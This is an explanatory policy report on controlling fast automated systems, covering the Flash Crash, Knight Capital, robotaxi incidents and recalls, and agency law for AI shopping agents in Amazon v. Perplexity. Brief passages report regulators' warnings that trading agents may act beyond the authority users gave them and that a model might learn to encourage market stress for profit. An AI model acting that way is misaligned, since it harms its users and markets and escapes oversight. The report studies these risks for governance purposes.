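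An exchange's matching engine keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book. It generally fills the best-priced offer first and, among offers at the same price, the one that arrived earliest. Trading firms therefore rent space for their servers close to the engine. Their programs follow rules that people wrote in advance, and often respond to a price change by sending or canceling orders in well under a thousandth of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button after seeing a light.

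Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $50.00 when news makes them worth $50.05. The dealer's program will try to cancel the offer, and a faster program will try to buy the shares first. A firm that waited for a person to decide would lose this race.

### 6 May 2010

The SEC polices American markets with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staffs issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* twelve days after the crash and a full report at the end of September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the full report at length. According to the regulators, the trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The market was already nervous when a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, set a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

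| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Accenture shares fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
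| 3:00 | Most shares have largely recovered |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop |

The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in a minute, the target would be about 1,800. Fast trading firms bought the early contracts, reached the limit of what they were willing to hold and began reselling them to one another. That reselling also counted as volume, so if it doubled the total to 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, although no new buyer had appeared. When the pause came, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

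Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms had switched off their trading programs, so ordinary customers' sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a cent that nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

### The dispute over the cause

Fast traders did not start the crash, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC. They examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, with the account behind each one. They found that the fastest traders behaved much as usual during the crash, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. On this account, the market had far less capacity to absorb sales than its normal volume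 suggested.

In 2015 the American government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to mislead other traders about supply. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year, but the plea did not settle whether his spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that it had. They found sell orders consistent with Sarao's conduct piling up far from the current price, but such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They preferred the regulators' explanation. Other researchers detected unusual order patterns hours before the crash, and Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the mutual fund's program never submitted orders priced to execute at once. But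 Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data, found that half of its orders were priced that way.

Researchers also disagree about why the fall stopped. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange and so has an interest in the answer, credited its trading pause, noting that futures stopped falling at that moment while shares kept going down. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving increasingly late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began labelling those trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. They tentatively suggested that traders may have returned because they could trust the data again.

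Six years after the Flash Crash, investigators still could not agree on its cause, even though they had the name on every account. Knowing who owns an AI agent will likewise be of limited help when thousands of agents react to one another. But the exchanges could install safeguards without knowing the cause, because a trading pause works the same way whoever started the fall in prices.

### 1 August 2012

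Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS had included a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-off setting. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

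From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began running Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders when it should have stopped. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

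Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened. They could not quickly tell where it came from, and the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The mistake was expensive both because the router was fast and because staff remained uncertain for 45 minutes.

### Limits before the trade

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010, and the first parts took effect in July 2011. The market access rule applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange, including orders that customers enter themselves through the broker's connection. A broker's systems must block orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year.

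The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. Its monitoring screen showed positions but not limits. Before the rule took effect, compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

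The case shows a limit of deterrence, which assumes that a firm knows it is skipping a safeguard. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, less than 3 per cent of what the accident had already cost the firm. A larger fine would probably have made little difference, because Knight believed it was complying. Knight needed someone to test the router, as steamboat inspectors tested boilers after 1852, but the rule largely left that to Knight. Even so, Knight covered its own losses, raising $400 million from investors within days. It completed its trades and merged with a rival the following year.

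A more recent accident in Europe shows more clearly what such limits can do. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and instead created an order for $444 billion. British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, found that its controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up warning, so the automatic block was much more useful.

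### Price bands and trading halts

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In May 2012 it approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which the exchanges introduced from April 2013. Under this system, nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 per cent either way for most large companies' shares during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate halts for the whole market date from 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Since 2013 they have stopped trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

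The evidence for halts is mixed. The 7 per cent halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and each time the market reopened in a reasonably orderly way, though nobody can say what would have happened without it. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered almost 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds, which made some funds harder to price when investors most wanted to know their value. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. Its thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent were so close together that investors apparently rushed to sell before the second closed the market.

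### Cancelling trades

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. They chose that cut-off afterwards, and an investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the 2:40 price got nothing back. In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that fixed the thresholds in advance. For events involving more than 20 stocks, the threshold was generally 30 per cent. On the day of Knight's failure, only six stocks had moved that far, so Knight had to keep the rest of its trades. Under the rule, Knight's trading partners could know which trades would stand, and most of the loss stayed with Knight, which had caused it.

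### Testing systems and recording orders

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and the larger off-exchange trading venues to test their systems, maintain backups and report serious failures. It does not cover brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight's router. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Firms covered by the rule still have system failures. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange left a backup system running overnight. As a result, many shares opened without the usual auction, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades.

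The consolidated audit trail is a database that follows each order from the customer through every broker and exchange. The SEC ordered the industry to build it in July 2012, three weeks before Knight's accident, but brokers began reporting to it only in June 2020. It helps regulators trace misconduct afterwards but cannot stop a bad order. Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool* describes a letter in which the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, considered replacing the present arrangement with direct oversight by the agency.

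### Why the stock market could be controlled

These safeguards rely on features of the stock market that regulators and exchanges built over many decades. The open internet has some of these features, mostly where payments occur.

| Feature | Stock market | AI agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Registered participants | A registered broker stands behind each order | Anyone can start an agent, and a website may not know whose it is |
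| Few venues | A small number of exchanges and other venues handle the trading | Agents can use millions of websites, though a few companies run most of the leading models |
| Central clearing | A clearing house guarantees trades and collects deposits from its members | Card networks do something similar for purchases, but nobody guarantees against a data leak |
| Reversible actions | Exchanges can cancel a trade before shares and money change hands | A bank can often refund a purchase, but nobody can recall a leaked medical record |
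| Machines that stop machines | Every order passes through a computer that can reject it | Spending caps and filters work only if the agent has to pass through them |

Exchanges can also recognise a suspicious trade from its price and quantity. No comparable measurement distinguishes an email an agent should send from one it shouldn't, or a file it should delete from one its owner needs. A developer could limit an agent to 100 deletions an hour, but the first file deleted might be the company's only copy of its accounts.

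Institutions can therefore control even very fast machines if they can define a bad action in advance and put an automatic check where the machine cannot avoid it. Both conditions hold fairly well for a payment card, but neither holds for an agent with unrestricted access to a company's files.

### AI agents that trade

Some AI agents already work in markets with these protections. In September 2026 Robinhood offered agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can tell an agent to look for opportunities overnight, cap how much it trades and require it to ask for approval. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents under an earlier, more technical version, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform.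 If those accounts made all the transactions, each averaged about 200 a day, far more than most people would want to approve. A language model is slower than Knight's router, but it can still make trades overnight before its owner wakes up and can intervene.

American regulators have mostly applied existing principles to these products. FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026) added that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that normal supervision relies on. In a spring 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He acknowledged that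 errors in widely used tools could spread at "an alarming speed", but said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy.

That principle is hard to apply when the parties disagree about who deployed the tool. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Robinhood described the outside agents that customers connected as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. It has taken a similar view of the agents it now hosts and compared their suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend. The comparison seems weaker for a service that Robinhood itself sells, and a friend who gives advice does not usually place the order. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats in Congress wrote to Atkins to ask whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties and what liability developers bear. They asked for answers by 31 July, but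 *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August.

The market access rule still requires the broker connecting an order to an exchange to check the order. The rule is less useful against many small orders that are individually reasonable. If 100,000 agents each sell $2,000 of the same share after reading the same false rumour, together they sell $200 million, possibly without any customer exceeding a limit. Foster and Sherman raised this danger of herding. The Bank of England had warned in April 2025 that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions, and that a model might learn to encourage market stress because it could profit from it.

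A price band would still interrupt the sale, because it responds to the price, not the number of sellers. But agents are moving into markets without price bands. In June 2026, Coinbase introduced a tool for agents that trade cryptocurrency, and in July Robinhood announced that it would extend its own service to crypto. Crypto exchanges operate around the clock and have no common trading halt, and many transfers cannot be reversed once the network confirms them.

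## Robotaxis under licensing, traffic and injury law

A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, meets situations its designers never listed, among people who never agreed to take part. An exchange can check the price of an order more easily than anyone can check a robotaxi's next move, because whether the car should stop, swerve or carry on depends on who is in the road and what they are about to do. California legalised road tests of self-driving cars in 2012, so institutions have had longer to prepare for them than for any other AI system that acts among the public.

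### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software finally detected the danger, it waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless braking.

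The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. A county attorney had already found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within a fortnight of the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests.

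The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause, but they also blamed Uber for doing too little about the boredom that sets in when people supervise a machine that nearly always works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. An office worker who approves an AI agent's actions all day could end up in the same position.

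Uber was in Arizona partly because of a dispute with California. In December 2016, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cancelled the registration of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which did not require one. Autoblog (2014) reported that a California permit cost $150 for ten vehicles, so the fee was very unlikely to be Uber's reason for refusing.

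### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides around the clock. Within days its cars had stalled at junctions, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The other state regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), had only the formal power to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It did neither, and instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

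On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, after which pulling over is usually sensible, so the car drove towards the kerb and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise staff showed DMV officials a video, which the DMV said ended before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the staff had meant the video to show what happened and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver.

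Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and $500,000 under an agreement with the Justice Department in which it admitted filing a false report. That was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when GM stopped funding robotaxis. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only cause. But Cruise never recovered its driverless permits, and losing them must have hurt it far more than the fines did.

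### Permits and insurance

California now grants permission in stages. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules adopted in April that require 50,000 test miles at each stage for an ordinary car and 500,000 for a heavy lorry. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver and six had permits to test without one. A robotaxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) made such a decision in August. It approved a passenger safety plan from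 Waymo, the Google sister company that dominates the American market, covering a larger service area and a new model of car.

State law also requires $5 million of insurance, an equivalent bond, or proof that the company can pay. This partly protects victims from companies that can't pay damages. *Fortune* put Cruise's settlement with the injured pedestrian at between $8 million and $12 million, which GM could afford. A start-up with only the required insurance might have left her several million dollars short.

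### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before the Assembly's June hearing. California now requires the same reports and will continue to require them if the federal government stops.

Crash reports don't cover cars that stop in the road without crashing. When much of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Human drivers also get stuck in blackouts, but cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way. The DMV had learned of such stoppages only from the news and social media. Its new rules require companies to report them, answer emergency officials within 30 seconds,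 and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. California will also fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

### Recalls that did not hold

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and fix it. When the defect is in driving software and the manufacturer runs the whole fleet, it can do this without bringing cars into a garage. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) indicates that Waymo changed its operations the same day, and the formal recall followed in May.

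A fast recall does little good if the fix doesn't work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with freeway roadworks. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, and NHTSA (2026) recorded a recall of 3,871 driving systems in June. Waymo later resumed the rides, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another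 tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard". The cars could still use city streets. The April rules let the DMV restrict a company by area, road type, weather or fleet size, so it did not have to choose between doing nothing and closing the service, the choice it had faced with Cruise. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order had no force. Uber had responded to California in 2016 by leaving, but Waymo had much more to lose, since it gave about 1.5 million rides in the state in September 2026 alone.

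At the end of November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned software that failed to keep cars stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had already corrected. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no fix except to keep its cars off freeways. A mechanic can confirm that a faulty brake part has been replaced, and Waymo can confirm that each car has the new software, but that doesn't show how the car will behave at the next set of roadworks.

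### Ticketing a car with no driver

Traffic law assumes a driver who can take a ticket, pay it and eventually lose a licence. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes police and states still working out how to punish the companies instead. Since 1 July 2026 (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), a California police officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself, and leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. The DMV can ask for the car's video and driving data.

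The notice carries no set penalty. Police need not send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly paper could not establish how police would check that the company had handed it over. The DMV therefore relies on the company to forward notices of its own violations, which is odd after the Cruise case. The notices will probably matter mainly as evidence when the DMV decides whether to restrict a permit.

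### Britain names a company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself. The authorisation names a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how the car drives. That company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but can still be prosecuted over matters such as insurance. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The car must drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or asleep.

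The government can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information is a crime, and a more serious one if it leads to death or serious injury, so the Act directly covers conduct like Cruise's. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't need to prove what went wrong in the software.

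Most of this is untested, because the government planned to bring the main scheme into force only in the second half of 2027. It opened an interim permit for driverless passenger services in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that London's first robotaxi service did not use it. The cars, from the British company Wayve, carry Uber passengers under an ordinary private hire licence, which requires a human driver. These drivers are in much the same position as Vasquez was in Tempe, and the new immunity does not cover them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) adds that the permit needs the consent of the city's transport authority, which had not published its criteria as of October.

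### Measured against human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the company's September 2026 update. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

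Waymo compares its rate of each type of crash per million miles with the human rate in the same areas, and publishes files that let outside researchers repeat the calculation (Waymo, 2025). The result is most reliable for common crashes. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, the company's figures to March 2026 showed 45 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies only about three actual crashes, and three more would have cut the reduction to about 87 per cent. Deaths are rarer still, and Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have produced only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

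The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies report even trivial bumps, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. Choosing which crashes to count took judgment, but at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203, and it is hard to believe that the researchers wrongly excluded the 139 needed to close the gap.

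California's test mileage can prove little about safety. At the same rates, an average human driver would have about 0.2 crashes of this kind in 50,000 miles, so a company could pass with no such crashes and still be much worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or 50,000 miles about every two hours.

Several limits apply to the comparison:

- **Location.** Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, the densest of the cities studied. The London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that American results will carry over to London's more complex roads, and the San Francisco figure gives it some support.
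- **Empty miles.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If that held for the miles in the insurers' study, the crash rate per mile of passenger travel would be about 2.5 per million. That would still beat the human rate, by closer to 40 per cent, although human taxi drivers also cruise for fares.
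- **Other companies.** Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo volunteers its mileage, and IIHS could not calculate a rate for anyone else. California's new rules require the mileage too.
- **Freeways and near misses.** Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so they reveal little about freeways. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November involved a collision, so a crash rate would have missed them all.

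A growing fleet can also have more crashes in total while its crash rate per mile falls, as happened with steamboats. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, though its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

### The five tasks on the road and online

Institutions detect robotaxi collisions well. They were slower to notice stoppages and near misses, although bystanders filmed some of them on their phones. Much of what an AI agent does happens on a server, where bystanders can't film it, and the deployer may have the only record.

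Harm caused by robotaxis became easier to trace to an accountable party once the cars had no human driver. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company that employed her. When a car has no driver, its number plate identifies the company that built the software and operates the car. Software agents have no equivalent of a number plate, and whether registration could provide one is a separate question. Their developer, deployer and principal may also be different parties, each with a reason to blame the others.

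Breaking the rules has serious consequences for a robotaxi company because, unlike someone starting a software agent, it needs permission to operate and can lose it. Regulators can also restrict robotaxis by location. The DMV could close the freeways to Waymo and leave the streets open, knowing that the company could enforce the order on every car. A developer can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from other people's computers.

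The DMV has been slower to revise its rules. It published a draft in August 2024, ten months after the Cruise collision, and finished the rules in April 2026. Waymo needed public roads throughout, so the state had some leverage over it while the rules were unfinished.

The human crash rate per mile may be the hardest of these advantages to reproduce. Police forces and insurers had counted human crashes for decades before anybody built a robotaxi, and miles driven can be measured the same way for both. There is no agreed equivalent for an agent that answers email and pays bills. One could count failures per task or per hour, but an agent may finish in a minute what takes a person a day. No one keeps national statistics on how often human assistants pay the wrong invoice or delete the wrong folder, so a court deciding whether an agent was careless would have little to compare it with.

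## Shopping agents, contracts and Amazon v. Perplexity

A shopping agent, unlike a robotaxi, can commit its user to a purchase. It accepts a seller's terms, enters a card number and orders goods in the user's name. If it orders the wrong thing, the user and the seller may disagree about whether there was a sale. Courts already have rules for such disputes, called agency law, because merchants have long bought and sold through employees and brokers.

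### Acting for someone else

In agency law, the agent and the principal are both people or organisations. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which the principal shows that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The agent must be loyal and reasonably careful. The principal must honour the contracts the agent makes with authority and reimburse the agent's expenses.

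Principals rarely spell out everything an agent may do, so an agent's authority includes whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier when the post would have cost $75. The boss probably has to reimburse the full $150, because the choice was reasonable given the urgency and the lack of other instructions.

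Apparent authority protects the seller. Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately forbids any order above $500. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can still hold the company to a $900 order, because the company made the manager look like someone who could place it. The company can then try to recover its loss from the manager. Desai and Riedl point out that without such rules, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones. An agent who hides that they are acting for someone else becomes personally liable on the contract, since the seller had only the agent's finances to judge.

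Software fits these rules only partly. Like an employee, it can misunderstand an instruction or exceed it, and sellers rely on what it does. But it can't agree to anyone's control, and it has no money to lose in a lawsuit. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, although some scholars would treat them as "constructive agents". The usual alternative is to treat the program as the user's instrument, so that any order it places is the user's.

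Desai and Riedl prefer to treat AI agents as tools, partly because companies could use software's own legal status to avoid responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a different danger that Kolt identified. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. If courts applied that rule to AI, an operator could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

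The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, provides that programs can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed their actions. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), 49 US states have adopted it. Australia similarly provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each automated step. Under these laws, a buyer can't escape a purchase just because a machine made it, but the laws don't determine who should bear the loss when the machine misunderstood the buyer.

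### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, and the airline later refused to refund the difference.

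Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

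*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a negligence decision that does not bind other courts. It was also a fairly easy case, because one company chose the chatbot, put it on its own website and stood to profit from the sale. A shopping agent usually works for the buyer, on a website whose owner did not choose it and may not want it there.

### Amazon sues

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. An optional feature, the Assistant, can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the Amazon store, and it repeated this when the Assistant began shopping there. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have shown Amazon that an AI agent was active and allowed Amazon to block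 it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling income.

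On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* describes the precedent behind the injunction, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company.

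Stays kept the order from ever taking effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) confirms. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, the day the order was due to start, that the Ninth Circuit had paused it during Perplexity's appeal.

### Who "accesses" a website

On 4 August a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. The panel's reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, so, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

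The Supreme Court had defined access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of it. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this intentionally, which the panel took to mean a person. It held that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, although California defines access more broadly.

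Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers were doing much more than filling in a form, because they were steering the Assistant through password-protected pages. The panel found no matching precedent. The company in *Power Ventures* had caused messages to appear on Facebook directly, and the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* had only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user.

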